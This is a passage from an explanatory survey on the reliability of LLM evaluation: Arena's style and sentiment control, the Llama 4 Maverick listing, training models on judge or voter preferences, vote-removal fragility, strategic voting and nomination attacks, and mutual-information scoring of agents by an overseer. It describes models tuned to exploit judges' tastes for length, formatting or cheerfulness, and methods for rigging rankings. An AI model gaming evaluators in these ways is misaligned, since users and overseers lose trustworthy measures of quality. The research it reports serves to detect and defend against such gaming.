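A style coefficient describes which answers win, and longer answers may win for good reasons. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression doesn't measure whether the explanation is useful, so it attributes part of the explanation's value to length.

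The size of the error depends on how much of the length effect reflects quality. Suppose one model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than another's, so style control removes 43 points from its lead. If half of the length effect comes from useful explanations, the correction is about 22 points too large. If voters simply like long answers, the full correction is right. The voting data look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show voters versions of one answer that differ only in length. LMSYS named randomised trials of this kind as future work.

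Arena's voters are also the people the ranking is meant to serve, which makes it harder to call their preferences errors. Arena wrote in July 2026 that rewarding style isn't incorrect, and that the greater worry is that good presentation hides mistakes. A style-controlled ranking is therefore best understood as a ranking for someone who doesn't care about length and markdown. It may be less useful than the uncorrected ranking to someone choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation.

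### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 models. Its launch statement, which the software developer Willison reproduced, credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Arena was then called. That score put it in second place, but Meta released a different version for download.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles and adding the released model to the ranking. It wrote in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In those battles, the experimental model consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

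The released version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post of 11 April that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That was below several models that had been available for months. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

The 30-place difference may not be due to style alone, because the two versions were different models and may also have differed in the quality of their answers. The case shows that a developer can produce a version that human voters like much better, and that anyone who uses its rank to judge the released model will be badly misled. It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* has a harsh headline but notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental.

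In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the four features in the original style control, with Gemini 2.0 Flash classifying each model's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With all these features in the regression, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to about 100 Elo-style points. Correcting only for length and markdown would leave that advantage in place, except where cheerful answers are also longer or more formatted.

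Tone shows even more clearly how hard it is to separate style from quality. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask a model to "roast" them. A harsh tone is then part of a good answer. The 64% figure is also a raw win rate, so it may partly reflect better models that also sound cheerful.

### Arena's rules and rankings in late 2026

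Arena now has stricter rules about what developers may submit, including one that would have covered the experimental Maverick. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants to list a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

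Developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the results and shares conversation data to help them improve their models. They can therefore choose the variant that voters like best, provided that they release it. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

Style control is still part of Arena's ranking method, according to a September 2026 copy of its *FAQ*, but it isn't the default on every leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the board for models with web search switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. The entry implies that style control was already the default on the ordinary text board. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

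New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its one-to-one chat sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one in the earlier conversation. It added a term for each effect in May. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes Scale AI's rival leaderboard of human votes, lists a control for loading time as well as for length and markdown. A regression on only the original four features would have missed all of these effects, and there may be others that nobody has looked for.

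In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking, off by default, that combines human votes with a direct measure of factual accuracy. For a sample of battles, a system of search agents checks the factual claims in both answers and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average wins a separate "factuality battle", and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie if those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer if they are false overall. By default, factuality battles have a weight of 25% in the combined ranking and human votes have the rest.

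Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found only a weak positive relationship between factuality and human preference. As the weight on factuality increased, GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Claude models had risen under style control in 2024. The two results cover different models and dates, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that controlling for style is a poor substitute for checking facts.

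The factuality score covers only claims that an automated system can verify on the web, and 24% of the sampled text battles contained none. It also doesn't measure whether an accurate answer was useful, which is why the votes keep most of the weight.

### Training on the preferences that decide the ranking

Developers can also train a model directly on a judge's preferences. The 2024 AlpacaEval table contains several likely examples. Of the 15 highest entries after length control, the three that had fallen furthest, by eight places each, all had PairRM in their names. PairRM is a small model that picks the better of two answers, and developers use it to label training data or to choose among drafts. The three entries averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo.

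Dubois and colleagues say that such losses are consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. That seems plausible, but we can't tell how much PairRM contributed without knowing how long the same models' outputs were before tuning. The largest fall in their published excerpt was near the bottom of the ranking, where Guanaco-13B dropped 12 places when its win rate fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. That drop mostly reflects how close together the weakest models were.

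Whitehouse and colleagues' training experiment shows more clearly what happens when a judge supplies the reward. Human raters found some improvement, so the training wasn't only exploiting the judge. But the improvement they found was less than half of what a second LLM judge's ratings showed, so anyone relying on that second judge alone would have greatly overestimated the gain.

*Style Outweighs Substance* tests more generally whether the models that LLM judges prefer are also better by other measures. Researchers often claim that a new training method works because LLM judges prefer the resulting models. The study assembled a large collection of benchmarks, SOS-Bench, to compare those preferences with more concrete measures of progress, and found no correlation. By contrast, Remeli and Hardt found that pairwise verdicts can recover a ranking by accuracy, but their judge had to pick the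 answer more likely to be correct, and they didn't test models optimised for pairwise comparisons. Judges' preferences can be a poor guide to models trained to satisfy them even if they are a good guide to ordinary models.

Training on human votes can also raise a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had tuned the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes from its own platform and on rewards based on explicit criteria. The model reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. Images have no answer length, but the same difficulty arises because the votes used to train the model and to rank it came from the same platform. The high rank shows that the training worked on those voters, but the rank alone doesn't show whether the images became better or just closer to the voters' taste.

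Arena also launched AutoEvals in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals ranks models without waiting for people to vote, using reward models based on millions of user preferences. A reward model predicts which answer people would choose, so it will probably reproduce their preference for length and formatting unless its designers correct for it. Because it can score any number of drafts, a developer with access to one, or to a good imitation trained on published votes, could tune a model against it far more intensively than against human voters.

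## Reanalyses of votes: how little it takes to reorder a leaderboard

Two models can trade places on a leaderboard even if only the set of votes changes. Researchers test how easily this happens by removing or adding votes in a platform's published data and fitting the Bradley–Terry model again. The test is cheap because it requires no new answers or judgments. Researchers can use it to measure how much a ranking depends on particular votes or on which other models take part, but not to learn why people voted as they did.

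### Removing two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes which model comes first. They used older data from Chatbot Arena, from its sister sites for images, web development and web search, and from MT-Bench.

| Data | Judge | Votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
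|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Nobody could find these votes by trying every combination. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang and colleagues therefore use an approximation. Every vote starts with a weight of 1, and calculus gives the rate at which the gap between two models changes as the weight $w_n$ of vote $n$ changes. If $\Delta$ is the gap and $S$ is a set of votes to remove, then

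$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \approx \Delta - \sum_{n \in S} \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w_n}$$

The researchers start with the models whose scores are closest. They remove the votes whose removal shrinks the gap most, then refit the ranking to confirm that the order changes, so every flip they report is real. Analyzing a dataset of about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop. But the approximation can miss smaller sets of votes, especially when several votes matter only in combination, so the numbers in the table are upper limits on the fewest votes needed to change the order.

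The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena separated two previews of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released less than three months apart. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to Vicuna-13B on a question about packaging Python code, and to another small model, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, on ideas for C++ projects. Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two led at first, but removing a model's losses should help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview was almost certainly second.)

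GPT-5.1 read both pairs of answers and judged GPT-4's clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. The search favours odd votes by design, because a loss to a much weaker opponent changes a Bradley–Terry score the most, so two strange votes among 57,477 are weak evidence of how common mistakes are. GPT-5.1, itself an LLM judge, may also have favoured GPT-4's answers because it saw them first both times.

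These votes also don't show that surface features caused the flip. GPT-5.1 described Vicuna's answer to the Python question as a brief overview that ended abruptly, so a preference for long answers would have pushed the voter toward the other answer. The refitted ranking uses only the models' names and the result of each battle, so removing votes can't show whether length or layout decided any vote.

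Removing votes at random affects the rankings much less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of votes in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed the same every time on every dataset except the human votes from Chatbot Arena. There, the leader kept first place in 77 trials, and in 97 when they removed only 0.1%.

### Why MT-Bench was sturdier

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because it uses expert voters and carefully written questions. This is plausible, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, whose abilities are far apart. The researchers' follow-up shows how much such gaps matter. When they removed all battles involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of 2. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63.

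Even 63 votes are only 0.1% of the Chatbot Arena total, far below MT-Bench's 2.7%. But these percentages make a leaderboard with many models look more fragile than it is, since most of its votes don't involve the leaders. The Chatbot Arena data include at least 45 models, so an average model appears in fewer than 5% of the votes, or about 2,500 at most. On MT-Bench, an average model appears in a third of the votes, or about 1,100. The 63 votes are therefore at least 2.5% of an average model's votes on Chatbot Arena, while the 92 on MT-Bench are about 8%. This reduces the difference from 25-fold to roughly threefold at most, and wider gaps between MT-Bench's six models could explain some of the rest.

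Rankings based on human votes and on LLM verdicts were about equally fragile. On Chatbot Arena, changing which models were in the top three took 29 human votes or 24 LLM verdicts, and changing the top five took 3 human votes or 9 LLM verdicts. A single vote of either kind was enough to change the top ten. On MT-Bench, the rankings based on LLM verdicts were more fragile. An LLM judge may repeat its verdicts more reliably than a person does, but that does little to stabilize a ranking if the judge rates the leading models nearly equal.

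### Near-equal models and confidence intervals

If two models are practically tied, their order on a leaderboard hardly matters as long as it also reports confidence intervals. This objection is largely right about the two GPT-4 previews, which came from the same company and had almost identical scores. A reader who saw their overlapping intervals would have had no reason to prefer either.

Huang and colleagues reply that interval-based rankings are fragile too. When they repeated the test with Chiang and colleagues' interval-based ranks, which allow ties, removing 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. However, this only means that a model joined or left the tied group. The result is less worrying than it sounds, because any rule with a cut-off has borderline cases.

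They also argue that intervals and vote removal measure different things. An interval shows how much a score would vary if chance had produced a different sample of votes. The usual calculation treats the votes as independent, although one person may cast several. Removing the most influential votes tests how much the result from the actual sample depends on a few of them. Both checks are useful, but the interval is usually more relevant to someone choosing between two models.

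Readers may ignore the intervals if the ranking never shows a tie. In March 2026, Hays, Li and colleagues reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena published intervals but gave every model its own rank. The model then in first place beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. This is a lead of 56 Elo-style points, or about 3 per place, so a model could fall several places without being noticeably worse. Companies still use these rankings to market their models, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* notes.

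The objection therefore removes much of the reason for alarm about two votes. But confidence intervals describe uncertainty among a fixed set of models, so they don't show how the order would change if models joined or left.

### How a third model changes the order of two others

Suppose 100 people compare two models. Of these, 48 prefer A and 52 prefer B, so B wins. A third model, C, then joins. The first group ranks the models A, C, B and the second ranks them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place on a voter's list, a model here receives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

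| Model | Points from the 48 | Points from the 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 52 | 148 |
| B | 0 | 104 | 104 |
| C | 48 | 0 | 48 |

A now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B would still beat either opponent head to head by 52 to 48. Social choice theorists call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the order of two candidates changes because of a third. A single LLM judge's preferences sometimes form a cycle, but this effect can occur even when nobody's preferences do.

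Bradley–Terry rankings behave in the same way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the model orders its competitors by their average win rate against all the others, which is the Borda count on a different scale. The reason is that the fitted strengths have to reproduce each model's total wins. If every pair has the same number of votes and $p_{ij}$ is the share that $i$ wins against $j$, then

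$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

A stronger model has a larger left side, so it also has a larger right side, which is its total win rate. In the example, A wins 74% of its comparisons on average, B 52% and C 24%. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes puts A about 115 Elo-style points ahead of B and predicts that A beats B 66% of the time, although the true figure is 48%.

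The proof assumes unlimited votes and equally frequent pairs. Arena doesn't pair models evenly, so its ranking can only approximate a Borda count. If a single strength per model explained all the votes, adding C would not change the estimated gap between A and B in the long run. The problem arises when voters want different things and the data don't record who wants what. Style control doesn't remove these differences between voters.

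Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that this way of combining preferences gives people a reason to misreport them. A supporter of A may be able to help it by voting dishonestly on B and C.

### Adding votes, models and prompts

The Borda count has well-known weaknesses in elections. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested whether leaderboards share them, using more than 100,000 published Arena votes on 55 models. They tried three kinds of manipulation:

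- In strategic voting, people vote to help one model, including in battles where it doesn't appear.
- In strategic nomination, someone enters extra models that lose to the favoured model but often beat its rivals.
- In strategic prompting, people ask more questions of a kind that the favoured model handles well. Their votes can be completely honest.

The researchers added the manipulated votes to the real ones, refitted the ranking and recorded how far each model could rise.

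| Manipulation | Amount added | Largest rise | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Nomination | 10 copies of one model | 15 places | Most rises were 1 to 7 places |
| Prompting | Up to 10,000 battles | 15 places | 500 battles were enough to move some models |
| Nomination and prompting | Both of the above | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

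The 45-place rise is an extreme case. Only nine models climbed more than ten places under the combined attack, far fewer than under strategic voting alone. Models were easiest to move up when many others had slightly higher scores, so some of the largest jumps in rank may reflect small changes in score.

Ten thousand votes is also a large share of the dataset, about 10%, although rises of two or three places often took less than 2%. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, but the largest dataset they tested was only twice the size of the original. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 10% would be over 500,000, though this is a long extrapolation. Leaderboards for code and search, with around 100,000 votes, are probably much more vulnerable.

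*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), an earlier study, reports an attack that needs fewer votes. It used about 1.7 million historical votes and found that adding a few hundred more could improve a model's rank. The number needed evidently depends a great deal on the target model and how many places it has to rise.

The nomination test probably overstates what a real attacker could achieve. It assumed each copy would get the same results as the original, so chance wins and losses counted again with every copy. Ten near-identical entries on a leaderboard of 55 would also be easy to notice.

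For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on a live leaderboard. Their strategic voting results assume that voters can identify the anonymous models and that the platform's bot detection doesn't stop them. The experiments show that the rankings are vulnerable, but they provide no evidence that anyone has manipulated one in these ways.

Even without manipulation, a model's rank can depend on which other models are included. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, from the real data and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. The family with the greatest effect on a given model moved it by one to four places, so the typical effect of a family must be smaller. Some of this is noise, since removing the same number of random battles also shifted ranks, but for several families the effect was larger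 than random removal could produce.

### Copies that benefit from luck

A developer can also gain by entering its own model several times, even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Each copy collects its own votes, so some copies will score higher by chance, and the developer can advertise the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had already demonstrated the effect on the live site, where identical copies of a model ranked several places apart, though their intervals overlapped.

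If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues simulated the effect of entering copies, using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair.

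This advantage comes from noise, so more votes reduce it. But they don't remove the dependence on irrelevant alternatives in the example with A, B and C, because 100 million voters divided in the same way would produce the same result as 100.

### Defences

Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own models for the platform. No model may then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A developer with two copies of a model has to choose one in advance, so a lucky score for the other no longer helps. But a developer who ranks its models wrongly can lower a good model's score. In a variant, the platform ignores the developer's ranking when the votes clearly separate the models. Neither version addresses the Borda problem, because the guarantee assumes that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

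To counter strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues suggest a harmonic count, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. In the example above, A would still beat B, but only by 74 points to 68. The researchers adapted the count to the Bradley–Terry model by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. At their preferred setting, this cut the largest rise from nomination from 15 places to 8, but it did not reduce the average best rise, which grew slightly from 2.74 places to 2.81. With the full harmonic weights, the average reached 4.39 places.

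Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in elections, and Nauru the harmonic version. Studies cited by Fleisig and colleagues found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, though apparently with much less success in Nauru.

Dishonest voting calls for different measures, such as verified accounts and checks for people whose votes always help the same model. These work less well if an attacker spreads the votes over many people. Strategic prompting is even harder to police because each vote may be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally, so that a large number of questions in one language can't dominate the ranking. But some languages in their data had only a few dozen battles. Equal weights would make each of those votes count far more than a vote in English, and the ranking could then depend even more on a handful of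 votes.

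## Theory: why scoring shared information should resist manipulation

The defences proposed for leaderboards limit who votes and how much each vote counts, but voters or judges still decide which answer is better. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025, revised 2026) instead propose using a language model as a critic that judges whether two answers come from the same source, such as the same news article or research paper. If the critic can match two models' summaries of the same article, and doesn't match summaries of different articles, both models must be passing on information about what they read.

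Robertson and Koyejo designed shared-information scoring for tasks where nobody can easily check an answer, such as reviewing scientific papers. They also argue that it is harder to manipulate. Markdown or a confident tone can make an answer look better, but editing a finished answer can't add information about its source. The mathematics is sound, but it rules out fewer kinds of manipulation than one might expect.

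### Zero-sum and cooperative scoring

In the January 2026 talk *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson (2026) compares the two approaches as games. In preference evaluation, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, so a model gains whenever its answer looks better than its rival's. In what he calls mutual evaluation, both models and the evaluator each get +1 when the models' answers share information. If one model removes information from its answer and the evaluator is accurate, all three payoffs fall to ½.

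The paper gives a general formula for this cooperative scoring. It calls the models agents and the evaluator the overseer. If $\hat I_{ij}$ is the estimated information that agents $i$ and $j$ share, the payments are

$$u_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \hat I_{ij}, \qquad u_{\text{overseer}} = \sum_i u_i$$

Suppose A and B share 0.6, A and C share 0.5, and B and C share 0.3. Then A receives 1.1, B 0.9, C 0.8 and the overseer 2.8. The overseer earns more by detecting more of the information that the answers share, so it has no reason to favour one agent. These payments only serve to analyse incentives, since the critic in the study is an ordinary language model following a prompt. Robertson and Koyejo leave trained overseers to future work.

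Ranking models by these scores on a leaderboard makes them compete again for first place. Two models alone would always tie, so a ranking needs at least three. In the example, A leads B by 0.2 because it shares 0.2 more with C. The 0.6 that A and B share counts equally for both, so neither can overtake the other by reducing it. But either can move up by sharing more with C, whether or not the extra information is useful.

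### Peer prediction

The idea comes from peer prediction, which studies how to reward people for honest answers that nobody can verify. The simplest scheme would pay two restaurant reviewers whenever they agree. But then both could always write "good" without visiting any restaurant, and a reviewer with an unusual opinion would do better to hide it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, describe these as the two main challenges.

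In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* explains that the predictions reveal what respondents know about other people's knowledge. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted, so a minority opinion can still score well.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, gives an example from Prelec's later work, which asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know it is not the capital also expect most others to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so Prelec's method picks it.

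According to Lu and colleagues, Miller and colleagues introduced the term peer prediction in 2005. Their scheme uses one person's report to predict a peer's, for example a 70% chance of "good", and pays the first person according to how accurate the prediction is. Honesty is the best response if everyone else is honest. However, the designer has to know in advance how people's opinions are related. Later schemes avoid this requirement by estimating the relationship from answers to many similar questions.

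Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) turned this into a general principle. They pay each person the mutual information between their report and a peer's, using a measure that can't increase when someone processes their own signal, so honesty is a best response whatever the others do. A reviewer who always writes "good" earns nothing, even if every other reviewer does the same, because a constant answer carries no information about the restaurant.

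Their proof for the many-question case assumes an unlimited number of questions, from which the scheme can learn how the answers are related. This is impractical for long texts, which rarely repeat. Robertson and Koyejo instead rely on what a language model has already learned about language, as do two related methods, GPPM and GEM.

### From shared information to a yes-or-no question

Mutual information compares real pairs, in which two reports describe the same source, with shuffled pairs, in which the sources were drawn independently. If the reports say nothing about their sources, real and shuffled pairs look the same. The more the two kinds differ, the more information the reports share. The general measure, called f-mutual information, is

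$$I_f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)P(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}\right)$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of the reports $x$ and $y$ in a real pair and $P(x)P(y)$ is their probability in a shuffled one. The fraction therefore gives how many times more common the pair is among real pairs. The function $f$ has to be convex, with $f(1) = 0$, so that the measure is zero when real and shuffled pairs are equally common.

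Different choices of $f$ give different measures. With $f(t) = t \ln t$, the formula gives Shannon information, the standard measure, in units called nats. With $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}|t-1|$, it gives TVD-MI, which is based on total variation distance:

$$I_{\text{TVD}}(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} \left|P(x,y) - P(x)P(y)\right|$$

TVD-MI is zero for independent reports and always less than 1. (Robertson and Koyejo drop the half in one place and Kong and Schoenebeck leave it out altogether, which doubles every value.)

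Nobody can add up this sum over all possible texts, but a critic can estimate it. Let $S$ be the set of pairs that the critic marks "same source". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs in $S$. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of shuffled pairs outside it, so $1 - \text{TNR}$ is the share of shuffled pairs that the critic wrongly accepts. Subtracting that from the TPR gives

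$$\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1 = \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \left[P(x,y) - P(x)P(y)\right]$$

This sum is largest when $S$ contains every pair with a positive difference and none with a negative one. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences balance exactly. The positive ones alone therefore make up half the sum of absolute differences, which is TVD-MI. No other choice of $S$ gives more, so

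$$I_{\text{TVD}}(X;Y) \geq \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

and the two sides are equal for the best possible critic. Medical statisticians have used the right-hand side since 1950 as Youden's J, a measure of how informative a diagnostic test is. A critic that always answers "same source" has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores zero, and so does one that guesses at random. The overseer therefore can't increase its payment by finding matches everywhere.

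For total variation, the best critic only has to decide whether a pair is more likely to be real than shuffled. Robertson (2025) explains in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that total variation is the only measure in this family for which such a yes-or-no critic is enough. For Shannon information, the critic also has to estimate how many times more likely the pair is to be real. TVD-MI therefore works with any language model that can answer a question, whereas GEM needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which some commercial services don't provide.

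### Why editing a report can't raise the true score

The resistance to manipulation comes from the data processing inequality. Suppose an agent turns its report $X$ into $X'$ without learning anything more about the source or about the other agent's report $Y$. Then, for any $f$ in this family,

$$I_f(X';Y) \leq I_f(X;Y)$$

For TVD-MI, a critic with the original reports could make the edits itself and then apply any test that a critic with the edited reports could use. The best critic for the originals must therefore do at least as well as any critic for the edited reports.

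This covers many of the surface changes that sway preference judges, such as the markdown in Soumik's test. Converting an answer from prose to markdown is only an edit, so it can't increase the information that the answer shares with another model's. If a model uses markdown in every answer, the markdown also appears in both real and shuffled pairs, so it doesn't help the critic tell them apart.

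For example, two agents might each judge papers to be "good" or "bad", use each verdict half the time, and agree on 90% of papers. In real pairs, both say "good" 45% of the time, both say "bad" 45% of the time, and each of the two mixed combinations occurs 5% of the time. In shuffled pairs, each of the four combinations occurs 25% of the time. Each combination's frequency differs by 0.2 between real and shuffled pairs, and TVD-MI is half the sum of these four differences, or 0.4. The best critic answers "same source" whenever the verdicts match. It correctly classifies 90% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, which also gives 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4.

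Now suppose one agent replaces its report with a coin toss half the time. The agents agree on 90% of papers when it is honest and on 50% when it tosses the coin, so they agree on 70% overall. Each of the four differences shrinks to 0.1, and the score falls to 0.2. Both agents lose half their payment, as in Robertson's talk, even though only one changed its behaviour.

| What one agent reports | Agreement | TVD-MI | Shannon information |
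|---|---|---|---|
| Its honest verdict | 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 nats |
| A coin toss half the time | 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 nats |
| A coin toss every time | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of its verdict | 10% | 0.4 | 0.368 nats |

With two possible verdicts, TVD-MI is the distance between the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the same difference by its largest possible value.

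The last row shows a weakness. An agent that always reports the opposite of what it believes loses nothing, because anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the original verdict. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a scheme with no prior knowledge of how the answers are related can't guarantee honest agents a higher score than agents who all swap their labels consistently. A language model has such knowledge and may well treat "accept" and "reject" as a mismatch, but any resulting penalty would come from how the critic reads the reports, not from the inequality.

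### Removing information without losing points

The inequality guarantees that an agent can't gain by removing information, but the agent may not lose anything either. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that honesty scores strictly higher requires a strictly convex $f$. The function for total variation consists of two straight lines, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Suppose a reviewer calls half of all papers "bad", a quarter "good" and a quarter "excellent". A second reviewer recommends 20%, 70% and 90% of the papers in these groups. TVD-MI is 0.30. If the first reviewer stops using "excellent" and calls those papers "good", TVD-MI is still 0.30, although the reports have become less informative. Shannon information falls from 0.209 to 0.193 nats.

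A longer report can leave out much more without lowering its score. Suppose there are 100 equally likely articles with different headlines, and two models summarise each article by repeating its headline. A perfect critic accepts every real pair of summaries and wrongly accepts only the 1% of shuffled pairs that happen to describe the same article. The score is 0.99, the highest possible with 100 articles if the two summaries are connected only through the article. Adding the article's main findings can't raise the score, and adding false findings won't lower it as long as the headline still identifies the article.

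Shannon information also reaches its maximum once each report identifies its source. A high score from a perfect critic would therefore show that the reports are specific, but not that they are complete or accurate. An imperfect critic may penalise errors because they make a match less obvious, but the theory doesn't determine how large the penalty will be. Robertson and Koyejo describe their method mainly as a signal that information has been preserved, not as a universal measure of quality.

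### How much shared information a sample can prove

The main theorem in the paper, Theorem 3.3, isn't directly about edited answers. It limits how much shared information an evaluator can prove from a finite sample. The evaluator wants to state that two agents share at least $B$, and to be right with probability $1-\delta$ whatever the true distribution of reports. With $N$ pairs of reports and any whole number $k$, the theorem puts a ceiling on $B$ that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - 1/k$:

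$$B \leq \frac{1}{M} f(M) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right) f(0), \qquad M = 2kN^2$$

The ceiling is $1 - 1/M$ for TVD-MI, where $f(M) = (M-1)/2$ and $f(0) = 1/2$. It is $\ln M$ for Shannon information, where $f(M) = M \ln M$ and $f(0) = 0$.

The proof constructs a simpler distribution that the sample can't rule out. This distribution keeps the $kN^2$ most common pairs of reports and replaces all the others with $kN^2$ equally likely ones. It has only $M$ possible pairs, so the information in it can't exceed the ceiling. Each of the rarer pairs has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$, so the chance that a sample of $N$ contains the same one twice is at most $1/(2k)$ under either distribution. If there is no repeat, an estimator that sees only how often each pair occurs can't distinguish the two distributions. A claim that must also hold for the simpler distribution therefore can't exceed the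 ceiling.

With 100 pairs and $k = 20$, $M$ is 400,000. The ceiling is 0.9999975 for TVD-MI and 12.9 nats for Shannon information. Doubling the Shannon ceiling to 25.8 nats requires squaring $M$, which takes about 63,000 pairs. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the Shannon ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In their version, a claim with 99% confidence can almost never exceed $2 \ln N + 5$, or 14.2 nats for 100 pairs. Robertson and Koyejo extended the result to other choices of $f$.

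This is a good reason to distrust a guarantee of very high Shannon information from a small sample, but it is a much weaker argument for TVD-MI. No TVD-MI score can exceed 1, so a ceiling of 0.9999975 rules out almost nothing, and it doesn't show that any estimator can get close to it. Both ceilings describe the same 400,000 pairs, but Shannon information can rise far beyond its ceiling there, while additional information can hardly raise a TVD-MI score. Large Shannon values may also be measurable in practice, since McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that has no guarantee but gave realistic results in their experiments.

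The theorem also assumes an estimator that only counts identical pairs. Long texts would give it almost no repeats to count, but the critic reads the words. The critic's error rates determine what an evaluator can prove. Suppose it correctly classifies 80 of 100 real pairs and 80 of 100 shuffled ones, all independent. The estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.057, so the evaluator can claim with about 95% confidence that the true TVD-MI is at least 0.51. This calculation is easy because the estimate combines two ordinary percentages, and that ease is probably a better practical argument for TVD-MI than the ceiling.

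### When two agents add the same useless detail

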